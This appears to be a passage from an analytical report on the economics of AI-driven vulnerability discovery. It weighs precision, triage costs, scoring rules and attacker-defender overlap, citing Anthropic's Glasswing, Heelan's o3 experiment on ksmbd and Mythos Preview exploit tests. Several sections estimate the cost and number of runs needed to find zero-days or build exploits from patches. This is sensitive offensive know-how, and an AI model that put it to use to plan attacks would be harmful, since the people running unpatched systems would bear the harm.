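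VulnCheck also questions the claimed precision, which rose from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November. Part of the explanation is that the "true positive rate", as defined in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code is hard to reach. A true positive can thus give the defender nothing to do. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, sign of impact.

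The definition cannot explain the whole increase, however. Between August and November, confirmed findings rose by 1,433 but reviewed findings by only 1,368. Even if every newly reviewed finding was real, Anthropic must also have changed some earlier verdicts or the way it counted them.

The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, about 22% of its 7,349 findings. VulnCheck gives the share as 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, most of which have no ledger entry. Anthropic had already sent many of the duplicates to maintainers before noticing that they described the same bug as another of its findings, so maintainers may have spent time on both.

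Claude's severity ratings were a poor guide to which findings deserved attention first. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. When nine in ten findings are in the top group, a busy team still has to do most of the sorting itself. Delay also wastes effort, as eighteen of the published findings already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

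All these counts leave out what the partners found in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, since companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own bugs quietly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic surveyed some of the partners and put their total at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic expects the project's full impact to be at least five times higher. The partners' total would far exceed the open-source results, but it counts verified bugs, and Anthropic gave no matching number of fixes.

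### Passing the checking to maintainers

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) acknowledged that human review was holding up the company's reports. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings without human review to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs.

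The service removes a delay for those projects. Across defenders as a whole, it moves triage work from paid reviewers to maintainers, and the total triage budget rises only if maintainers have time to spare. Stenberg names more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Git, Python and the Linux kernel, that are struggling with the number of security reports.

Stenberg's own project, curl, has many billions of installations. It ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported vulnerabilities. As chatbots spread, the project received more and more reports that were polite and confident but worthless. One described a flaw in a function that did not exist, with invented debugger output and a crash that never happened. Stenberg writes that answering "This isn't real" many times a day is exhausting. Curl ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

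Reports to curl kept arriving at a high rate, but their quality improved. Most are now technically correct, and many include a way to reproduce the problem. The remaining weakness is that the tools often label real bugs as vulnerabilities when the bugs don't affect security. Duplicates are common because several people run the same tools on the same code. Confirmed vulnerabilities are usually quick to fix, so most of the project's work goes into assessing reports.

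Stenberg also finds that better reports take longer to assess. The triage budget is a number of hours, so the number of findings a team can check depends on how long each one takes. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a month. If reports take half an hour each and 5% are real, the maintainer can check 80 and confirm four vulnerabilities. If better reports take four hours each and 40% are real, precision is eight times higher, but the maintainer can check only ten and still confirms four.

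Anthropic's models fell well short of the dashboard's 94.2% at curl. Garrity reports that an early batch of five Mythos findings contained one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg had received 45 more by 6 November. Of the 34 he had looked into, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting a decision. Precision was therefore 24% among the 25 decided reports, and will be between 18% and 44% for all 34.

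The comparison with curl shows how much precision can depend on who decides which findings are real. But one project cannot show that the dashboard is wrong. The curl reports had not gone through Anthropic's outside reviewers, and the dashboard's definition of a true positive is broader than a maintainer's. Experts have also searched curl's code so thoroughly that few serious flaws may remain, and when real flaws are rare, a larger share of findings will be false.

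### Scoring rules that charge for false positives

A benchmark that rewards only correct findings encourages a model to report everything it suspects. DARPA, the US military's research agency, discouraged this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software. In the 2025 final, a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two points and a working patch up to six. The organisers then multiplied the points by

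accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. The multiplier is almost 1 when 90% are accurate, 0.94 at 50%, 0.68 at 25% and 0.34 at 10%.

Suppose a system has ten findings that are certain to be correct, each worth one point. Submitting only these scores 10. The system also has 20 doubtful findings, five of which are real. Submitting these too makes 15 of 30 findings correct, and the score rises to 15 × 0.94, or about 14. Finally, the system has 100 very unlikely findings, five of which are real. Adding these makes 20 of 130 correct, which lowers the multiplier to 0.49 and the score to below 10. The best strategy is therefore to submit the doubtful findings but not the very unlikely ones.

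A real team may want a larger penalty for false positives. In the example, the first 15 reduce the score by only 6%, but at four hours each they would take someone 60 hours to check. The rule suits a contest in which automatic tests do the checking, but it is too lenient for a project like curl, where people check every report.

Another approach is to limit the rate of false alarms and measure how many flaws a system detects within that limit. Ding and colleagues did this in 2024 with PrimeVul, a benchmark of vulnerable and harmless functions. They adjusted each detector to flag at most 0.5% of the harmless functions, then measured the share of vulnerable ones it missed. This prevents a system from improving its score just by flagging more code.

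Even a 0.5% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when flaws are rare. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them vulnerable, a detector that catches eight of the ten would also flag about 50 harmless functions, for a precision of 14%. If the team ran the detector ten times and collected everything that any run flagged, the false-alarm rate would rise to 4.9%, assuming the false alarms are independent, and the team would have almost 490 harmless functions to check. A fair comparison between one run and ten would require making the ten-run search stricter until its combined list met the same 0.5% limit.

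### Matching findings to known bugs over several runs

A false-alarm rate is easy to define when a system gives a yes or no for each function. AI penetration testers, which attack a running application as a hired hacker would, instead write reports in ordinary language. Two reports may describe the same bug in different words, and one vague report might fit several bugs. *From Controlled to the Wild* proposes a way to score such reports and tests it on three deliberately vulnerable applications, for which security experts had listed 108 known vulnerabilities.

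A language model first compares each finding with the list of known bugs and marks every bug the finding might describe. An algorithm then matches as many findings to bugs as possible, using each finding and each bug at most once. Suppose finding A could describe bug 1 or bug 2, and finding B could describe only bug 1. Pairing A with bug 1 would leave B without a match, so the algorithm pairs A with bug 2 and B with bug 1. If five findings describe bug 1 and nothing else, only one earns credit. In a test on 50 findings that experts had already judged, the chosen language model led to about one mistake.

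The researchers ran each system three times per application and scored the runs both separately and as one combined list. No system found all the known bugs in a single run. Combining runs always improved coverage (the share of known bugs that a system found), but the false positives added up too. To weigh the two, they used a standard score called F0.5, which counts precision more heavily than coverage:

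F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × coverage / (0.25 × precision + coverage)

In a hypothetical example, a system with 80% precision and 30% coverage in one run scores 0.60. If three runs together raise its coverage to 45% but lower its precision to 40%, its score falls to 0.41, even though it has found 50% more bugs.

Something like this happened with PentAGI, an open-source testing agent, when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining its runs lowered precision so much that the combined list scored below its average single run. Another agent, Strix, nearly doubled its coverage over three runs with the same model and stayed fairly precise, which gave it the best combined score. The researchers suggest that the variation between Strix's runs may be an advantage, since different runs explored different parts of the application.

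The list of known bugs is incomplete, so an agent may report a real flaw that the experts missed, and the scoring will count it as a false positive. The researchers therefore recommend that experts regularly review the findings that match no known bug, add the real ones to the list and recalculate the scores. This review is also triage, so the people who run the benchmark need a budget for it too.

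## Two real searches scored for both sides

Few published searches give enough detail to score the same runs for both an attacker and a defender. A small experiment from 2025 comes closest, because the researcher counted the model's wrong reports as well as its right ones. Anthropic's 2026 search of OpenBSD found a much subtler flaw, but a defender can't answer most of their questions from the published figures.

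### A known bug in Linux's file-sharing code

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan described testing OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He wanted to see whether o3 would find a flaw he had already found by hand. When someone logs in again on an active session, ksmbd frees the memory that holds the user's record. If the new login then fails, other parts of ksmbd may still try to use the record. This kind of flaw, called a use-after-free, can let an attacker corrupt the kernel's memory.

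Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws and urged it to report nothing if in doubt. o3 had no tools, so it couldn't run the code. Over 100 runs with the same prompt, it found the flaw 8 times and reported no bug 66 times, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These counts add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. All three models are long out of date, but the counts still make a good worked example.

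An attacker needs one correct report. With an 8% chance per run, the pass@k formula gives a 57% chance of at least one in 10 runs and a 90% chance in 28. But the 8% rate is based on eight successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%, so reaching a 90% chance could take between 14 and 65 runs.

The attacker also has to work out which reports are correct. On average, 28 runs would produce about two correct reports and eight false ones. An attacker who tests each report as it arrives, for instance by trying to crash a spare machine, would discard three or four false ones before reaching a correct one. Heelan told a reader that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the results were nonsense, as long as there was some way to verify them.

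The 100 runs give a defender 36 reports to read, of which 8 are correct, for a precision of 22%. All eight describe the same bug, so the defender has one bug to fix. Reading the reports would take 18 hours at half an hour each, or 144 hours at four hours each, although duplicates should go faster once somebody has confirmed the first.

The attacker and defender reach their first correct report equally quickly, usually within the first four or five reports they check. The attacker can then stop, but the defender has to read the remaining reports, none of which described a second flaw in this case. Those later reports account for most of the defender's extra checking.

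The duplicates helped somewhat with fixing the bug. Heelan had proposed clearing ksmbd's pointer to the user's record straight after freeing the memory. But two connections can share one session, and the second could still use the record in the brief gap before the pointer is cleared. o3 made the same mistake in some reports but recognised in others that this fix was not enough. Heelan concluded that he would in theory have produced a better fix with o3's help, but he doubted that he would have read so many mostly wrong reports carefully enough to notice the flaw.

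### Giving the model more code

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known bug only once, but the other results included a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about. One connection could log off and free the user's record while another connection on the same session was still using it. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, which would mean a precision of around 2% if he was counting reports.

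| | Login code only | All commands |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the known bug | 8 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Runs for a 90% chance of finding it | 28 | 230 |
| Input tokens per success on the known bug | 340,000 | 10 million |
| Precision | 22% | about 2% |
| Different real bugs found | 1 | 2 |
| Previously unknown bugs found | 0 | 1 |

The second search's pass@1 on the known bug was one-eighth of the first's, and its reports were much less precise. But only the second search found a flaw Heelan didn't already know about. The first could not have found it however many times it was run, because its input did not include the log-off code. An attacker looking for a zero-day would also have preferred the second search.

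An automatic scorer that checked only for the known bug would have marked the run that found the new one as a failure. Heelan discovered the new bug by reading the output, which is the same work that makes false positives time-consuming for a defender.

The first search also seems to have used fewer tokens than it would have for someone who didn't know about the bug. Heelan knew where the bug was, so he could choose the right command and include just enough of the surrounding code. He also named the right type of flaw in the prompt. Without this knowledge, a searcher would have to repeat the small search for every command. The large input needed about 30 times as many tokens per success, so if ksmbd had 30 commands of similar size, the small searches would together need about as many tokens per success as the large input.

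### The $50 run and the $20,000 search

Anthropic's OpenBSD search has a similar problem on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues report that the thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was the 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the search also produced "several dozen more findings". The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they say this number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

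Nobody could have bought the successful run on its own, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would find the flaw. The cost of finding it therefore includes the other runs. The average run cost under $20, so $50 would have paid for two or three. Picked at random, they would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of including the successful one.

The $50 figure is more relevant once the vulnerability's location is public. After OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March, an attacker targeting unpatched machines no longer had to search the whole system.

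In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep tested how much this kind of knowledge helps. It gave five other models eight runs each on the whole file that contained the flaw. None fully identified it. Only one of the 40 runs named the right function as its main finding, and even that run missed part of the explanation. When Semgrep supplied just the faulty function, Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three parts in every run, and all three once. Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the flaw every time.

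Eight failures are weak evidence that a model could not find the flaw in a full search, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31% per run. But results improved after Semgrep narrowed the input, which shows that much of the difficulty was knowing where to look.

AISLE, a company that also uses AI to find vulnerabilities, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that even a small open-weight model identified the core of the flaw when given the isolated code. Semgrep objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaw worked, and that finding a published vulnerability again means little without a count of the false positives that came with it. AISLE's result is therefore good evidence that cheap models can recognise this flaw when someone points to it, but it does little to show that they could have found it for a few dollars.

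Counting failed runs changes the cost less when most runs succeed. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to pick the most promising of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It picked 40, and more than half of the attempts worked. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, counting them would less than double the cost per working exploit. In the OpenBSD search, counting all the runs raises the cost of the discovery from $50 to $20,000, a factor of 400.

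### What an attacker should quote

For an attacker planning a similar search of a similar system, $20,000 is a starting estimate. That total covers all thousand of Anthropic's runs, and an attacker could spend less by stopping at the first usable flaw. The search began with the most promising files, including those that handle data from the internet, so it may have reached this flaw early. Anthropic has not said which run found it, but if it was the hundredth, the cost up to that point would have been about $2,000.

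One success is also very little to base an average on. If the thousand runs were repeats of one experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the expected cost per success would be about $3,600 to $790,000. The runs mostly covered different files, so this range is only a rough guide. Mythos Preview might find the flaw nearly every time it reads that file, or this success might have been luck. Running it a hundred times on the old version of the file would show which, for about $2,000 at the average price per run.

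The attacker's goal also matters. This flaw crashes a machine but does not give control of it. Carlini and colleagues call it the most critical one they found in OpenBSD, so the other findings presumably did not allow a takeover either. If so, an attacker who wanted control would have gotten nothing for the $20,000. By the earlier rule for zero successes, finding a flaw that gives control with similar searches would probably cost at least a third of that, about $6,700.

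That is not very reassuring, because the prompt also affects what a search produces. When Carlini and colleagues used the same set-up on FreeBSD, a related operating system, they also asked for exploits. After several hours of scanning hundreds of files, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that gives full control of a FreeBSD file server to anyone who can reach it over the internet.

### What a defender should quote

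A defender pays for the whole search and for checking the findings, so the cost per bug fixed is that total divided by the number of distinct bugs fixed. For OpenBSD, only the search cost and one of the fixes are public.

The missing numbers greatly affect the cost per confirmed bug. If there were 40 findings in all, each would have cost up to $500 to produce. Four hours of checking at the hourly rate implied by the Contrast Security example would add about $290 per finding. If 90% of the findings were real, in line with the precision Anthropic reported for serious findings across its open-source search, each confirmed bug would cost about $880. At the 24% precision seen in the decided curl reports, it would cost about $3,300. Either figure would double if half the real findings were duplicates.

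The search costs more than the checking in this example, whereas checking made up nearly all the cost of the Contrast Security scan. A defender searching well-tested code like OpenBSD's could therefore save a lot if tokens were cheaper. The difference between the two searches depends partly on how many reports each produces, and Anthropic's set-up asks the model to discard minor reports before a person sees them.

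The cost per fixed bug is probably higher still. About five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck found that projects with any fixed findings had an average of 1.79. If OpenBSD were typical of those projects, the search alone would have cost about $11,000 per fix. Anthropic's search of FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and had led to at least three fixes by early April, or at most $3,300 per fix. More reports were still pending.

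Even the value of the one public OpenBSD fix is debatable. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could use such a flaw to crash machines repeatedly and bring down company networks. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, a review of the system's next release, notes that OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw with only three lines of code and classed the patch as a reliability fix. Plura doubts that anyone had ever triggered the crash in practice. A defender who counts only official security fixes would score this part of the search as zero.

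However, the patch came out two weeks before Anthropic announced the flaw, so people who installed updates promptly were already protected. Reporting and fixing went well, at least for this bug.

### What the missing data rule out

Anthropic has not published how many hours people spent checking the OpenBSD findings, or how many of those findings were real and distinct. So outsiders can't calculate the search's precision or its cost per confirmed bug, or tell whether it was a better use of money than hiring a human expert. Public records don't supply these figures either. As of 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists several vulnerabilities in FreeBSD but none in OpenBSD. It omits even the 27-year-old flaw, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a finding was false or unfixed.

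Heelan also leaves out the hours and dollar cost of his experiment, and he doesn't say whether the 28 false positives repeated a few mistakes or were all different. If they were all different, a defender could have put the real bug first by ranking findings by the number of matching reports, since the bug had eight. But if o3 had made one mistake 20 times, that ranking would have put the mistake first.

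Missed bugs are harder to count. Heelan could score all 66 "no bug" answers as wrong because he knew the code contained a flaw. But when Mythos Preview found nothing in an OpenBSD file, nobody could tell whether the file was safe.

OpenBSD's later patches include possible examples of missed bugs. On 20 October its developers fixed a kernel memory error, which they classed as a security fix, that attackers could trigger remotely on some machines with a particular encryption setting. Mythos Preview may have missed the error or never examined that file. The error may also have been one of the several dozen findings, or it may have entered the code after the search. These possibilities imply very different levels of coverage, so a defender cannot tell from the published results how much of the danger in OpenBSD the $20,000 search removed.

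## When attacker and defender find the same bugs

A defender's search makes software safer only if it removes bugs that attackers would otherwise have found. The defender therefore does not need to find every bug, only those that an attacker would find first. The benefit of the search depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap.

### A lone attacker against a huge testing team

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson made the classic argument that attackers and defenders will find few of the same bugs. He imagined a large program such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and ten million hours of testing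 a year.

After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian, by Anderson's count, has found 100,000. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is 10%. Brian has also sent Microsoft so many reports that the company has stopped reading them. Anderson's count is too high, because at these rates Brian would find about 10,000 bugs in ten million hours. That lowers the chance that he has found Paddy's bug to 1%.

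Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. Even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs only 100 volunteers, and their combined effort is still far less than Brian's. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Developers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, but Anderson doubted that this would happen soon because it would make applications harder to write.

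### The bugs left for the attacker

Anderson's example treats all bugs as equally hard to find. For AI searches, we can drop that assumption and count runs instead of hours. Let pᵢ be the chance that one run finds bug i. The defender makes n runs and fixes every bug they find, and the attacker then makes m runs with the same model.

The defender misses bug i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If the bug is still there, the attacker finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ. The attacker gets the bug only if both happen, so we multiply the two and add up the results for all the bugs:

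expected bugs left for the attacker = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵐ]

Suppose a program has 100 bugs, each run has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, and the attacker makes ten runs. If the defender does nothing, the attacker finds 9.6 bugs on average. If the defender first makes 100 runs and fixes the bugs it finds, the attacker finds about 3.5. If the defender makes 460 runs, the attacker finds about 0.09.

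The defender's first 100 runs remove 63 of the 100 bugs, but the attacker still has a 97% chance of finding at least one of those that remain. After 460 runs, when about one bug is left, that chance falls to 9%. When an attacker needs only one bug, the defender's later runs therefore provide most of the protection.

Real bugs vary in difficulty. The next table follows a single bug when the defender makes 100 runs and the attacker makes ten.

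| Chance that one run finds the bug | Defender misses it | Attacker finds it if it is still there | Attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 65% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 37% | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the defender makes far more runs than the attacker, the most dangerous bugs are those with p close to 1/n, where p is the chance of finding the bug in one run and n is the defender's number of runs. The defender had a fair chance of finding these bugs but may have missed them. Much easier bugs are less dangerous because the defender almost certainly removes them, and much harder ones because the attacker will almost certainly miss them too.

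### Slow fixes, blind spots and rare bugs

The model assumes that the defender fixes every bug it finds before the attacker starts. If the defender has fixed only 90% of them by then, 460 runs leave the attacker with about 1.04 bugs instead of 0.09, and extra runs cannot bring that below 0.96. At the 12% patch rate on Anthropic's dashboard in November, the same search would leave 8.4 of the original 9.6 bugs.

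The two sides may also use different models. Suppose the defender's model can never find ten of the 100 bugs, while the attacker's model has a 1% chance per run of finding each of the 100. After 460 defender runs, the attacker again finds about 1.04 bugs on average, nearly all of them among those ten. Being unable to find a tenth of the bugs does as much harm as leaving a tenth of the discoveries unfixed. If the defender instead uses the attacker's model for half of the 460 runs, the average falls to 0.18.

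The defender is even worse off when a program has many rare bugs. Suppose a program has 10,000 bugs and each run has a 0.01% chance of finding any given one. A single run finds one bug on average, as in the program with 100 bugs. But after 460 defender runs, the attacker's ten runs still find 9.5 bugs on average. The defender would need about 47,000 runs to reduce this to 0.09.

A defender can tell these two programs apart by looking at duplicates. A hundred runs would produce about 100 correct findings in either program, but in the program with 100 bugs they would describe only 63 different bugs, while in the program with 10,000 nearly all would be different. The expected number of new bugs from the next run is roughly the number of bugs that exactly one run has found, divided by the number of runs so far. That gives 0.37 for the program with 100 bugs and 0.99 for the one with 10,000. Duplicates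 waste triage time, but they are also a sign that the search is running out of bugs this model can find, though the program may still contain bugs it can't.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Better and cheaper models help both sides to search. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when this happens. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities, A the number the attacker finds on average and D the number the defender finds. If the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, a share (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds are unknown to the defender, so

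expected zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither side has found everything.

If there are ten vulnerabilities and an attacker and a defender find one each, the attacker has 0.9 zero-days on average. If they find five each, the attacker has 2.5. At nine each the average falls to 0.9, and at ten each it is zero. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same bugs when each finds only a few. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found most of the bugs the attacker finds.

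The same thing happens when we count runs. If there are 100 bugs, each with a 1% chance of being found per run, and both sides make one run, the attacker finds on average about one bug that the defender misses. That average rises to 25 at 69 runs each, then falls to about one at 460 and 0.004 at 1,000.

The defender's starting point also matters. To get one zero-day on average out of the ten vulnerabilities, an attacker has to find two if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

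Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that the defender benefits when the two sides tend to find the same bugs. They thought automated tools might find the same bugs more often than people do. They therefore considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but expected a decisive advantage for defenders who could find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones arrived.

That last condition is hard to meet because developers keep adding bugs. Suppose they add ten a month to a program, each run has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, and the defender makes 100 runs a month. About six bugs will then remain after each month's runs, however long the defender continues.

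Two theoretical papers model this race. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats vulnerabilities as a changing set that attracts attackers until someone patches them. In its main model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, so better discovery is not enough if patching stays slow. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds that triage gets worse when staff are overloaded. Above a certain rate of discovery, the growing backlog leaves an organisation more exposed. Neither result shows where real organisations stand, because that depends on rates few of them publish.

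### How often people found the same bugs

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery among human researchers. RAND, a research organisation, studied 207 zero-days. According to CyberScoop, it estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year and 40% within 14 years. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining bugs every year, they would find 56% within 14 years. The lower estimate of 40% would be expected if they found the easier bugs first. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) give an average life of 6.9 years for RAND's zero-days and warn that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the period examined.

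*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, notes that a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for three years. In the paper's data, 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the rate reached 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

The two studies measured different things. RAND asked how often other people found bugs that someone was keeping secret, whereas Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular products such as Chrome and Android, which many people search at the same time. RAND's figure is probably too low, because two attackers who secretly held the same bug would not appear in the data. A critic on the blog hboeck points out that nobody could calculate the true rate without knowing every zero-day that every group had found.

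Both rates depend on how hard people were searching at the time. In the run model, the chance that n defender runs have already found a bug that the attacker later finds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a bug with p of 1%, this is 10% after ten runs, 63% after 100 and 99% after 460. Rates from 2017 are therefore poor estimates now that anyone can buy thousands of runs.

### AI tools that report the same bugs

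By 2026 the Linux kernel's developers were seeing far more rediscovery. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports. Reports had risen from two or three a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026, and most were correct. Tarreau said that duplicates now came in daily, which had "never happened before".

Some increase in duplicates was inevitable, because twenty times as many reports make about 400 times as many pairs that could match. But the timing suggests that the tools also tend to find the same bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* page warns that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bug at once, often on the same day. If seven reports a day were random picks from 1,000 equally findable bugs, two reports from the same day would match only about once in seven weeks. The overlap may come from similar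 models, or from an event such as a new model's release that sends many people to the same code. The developers have not published a duplicate rate that would help to settle this.

Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that Torvalds, the Linux kernel's lead developer, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools" for making the security list almost unmanageable. He also complained that people kept having to reply that a bug had been fixed a week or a month ago. These late reports are a burden, but the defenders had already fixed each bug, so an attacker running the same tool on the updated code would not have found it.

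Finding the same bug as the attacker helps the defender much less when both find it on the same day. The attacker can start on an exploit at once, while the defender still has to write a fix and get it to users. The kernel developers now tell people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, on the assumption that others will have found it too. This wording, which Tarreau (2026) proposed in May, also includes a request not to publish the input that reproduces the bug.

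### Are bugs sparse or dense?

Security researchers call bugs sparse when a program has so few findable ones that each fix removes a noticeable share of an attacker's options, and dense when there are so many that fixing one hardly changes what an attacker can find. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers were unlikely to have found the bugs that defenders find, so searching for them did little to reduce the supply of zero-days. Anderson's example of a million bugs supports the same conclusion.

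Mozilla is more hopeful. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla had just fixed the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 earlier in the year.

Those figures can also support the opposite view. A developer who fixed the first 22 bugs and then saw Opus 4.6 find nothing more might have thought the work was nearly done, when a better model could find more than ten times as many. The number of bugs can be finite and still large, and each new model brings more of them within reach. The searches may also have differed in size. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a similar jump across 21 organisations, where the number of serious vulnerabilities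 published was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, so older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same money.

The best evidence for sparse bugs comes from curl, where Mythos Preview's first reports contained only one low-severity vulnerability. Several AI scanners had already searched the code, and Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier models had found nearly everything Mythos Preview would have found. The low-severity vulnerabilities in later reports weaken that conclusion only a little. Serious bugs may therefore be sparse in curl while minor ones are not. Few programs have been examined as closely as curl, so it is weak evidence about ordinary business software.

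### Two bugs behind 181 exploits

Exploitable bugs can be sparse even where bugs in general are not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test on 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed the underlying bugs in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview worked on the browser's JavaScript engine in a program that imitated the part of Firefox that runs web pages, without the sandbox and other outer defences.

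To succeed fully, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. A controlled crash counted as partial success. Anthropic ran the model five times for each crash category, 250 times in total, and told it to start from that category. But the model could survey all the crashes and choose which one to develop.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits and achieved partial control in 29 more runs. Anthropic found that almost all the successful runs relied on the same two bugs, even when they had started from different categories. It then repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs. The results below come from *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts.

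| Model | Full exploit, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full exploit, without the two bugs | Full or partial, without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

With both bugs present, two runs would give an attacker using Mythos Preview a better than 90% chance of a working exploit. Despite the 181 exploits, the defender has only two urgent patches to make, which together remove about 94% of the measured success.

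The remaining 4.4% still matters to an attacker who can retry. If every run had that chance, 52 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The two patches raise the number of runs needed for each exploit about sixteenfold, but they don't make an exploit impossible. Anthropic says Mythos Preview used four different bugs to gain full control, so the remaining successes presumably came from the other two. Patching those as well might have brought the measured rate close to zero, at least for this model and this set of crashes.

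After the two patches, Mythos Preview could still cause a controlled crash nearly every time, but could rarely turn it into a working exploit. The combined rate of full and partial success went from 84.0% to 85.2%, so that figure alone would make the patches look ineffective.

Without the two bugs, Sonnet 4.6 explored others and made more progress. Anthropic suspects that it had also recognised the two as the best candidates but lacked the skill to exploit them. A fix can therefore push a weaker attacker towards a bug that suits them better, although there were too few full exploits, about two in 250 runs, to show that this happened for complete attacks.

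Defenders could use this kind of test to decide which bugs to fix first. Maintainers often disagree with a model's severity ratings, so instead of relying on those ratings, a defender could have the model try to exploit a set of bugs and then fix the ones it keeps choosing. This works if attackers' models make the same choices. In this test, the agreement was between runs of one model and, if Anthropic is right about Sonnet 4.6, between two models from the same company. Models from other developers might choose differently. The test also began with known crashes, so it does not show how often an attacker would find those two bugs.

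### When a fix shows attackers the bug

After a bug is fixed, it remains as an N-day on machines without the update, though the discussion so far has treated it as gone. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview little more than a vulnerability's number in the public catalogue and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working Linux exploits on its own. One exploit, which combined two bugs, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A skilled researcher would previously have needed days to weeks for each bug.

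These bugs had been public for more than a year, so the model might have remembered something about them. In a few cases it referred to published exploit instructions. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new bugs. In Irregular's test, described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol also used a fix that was only 55 minutes old.

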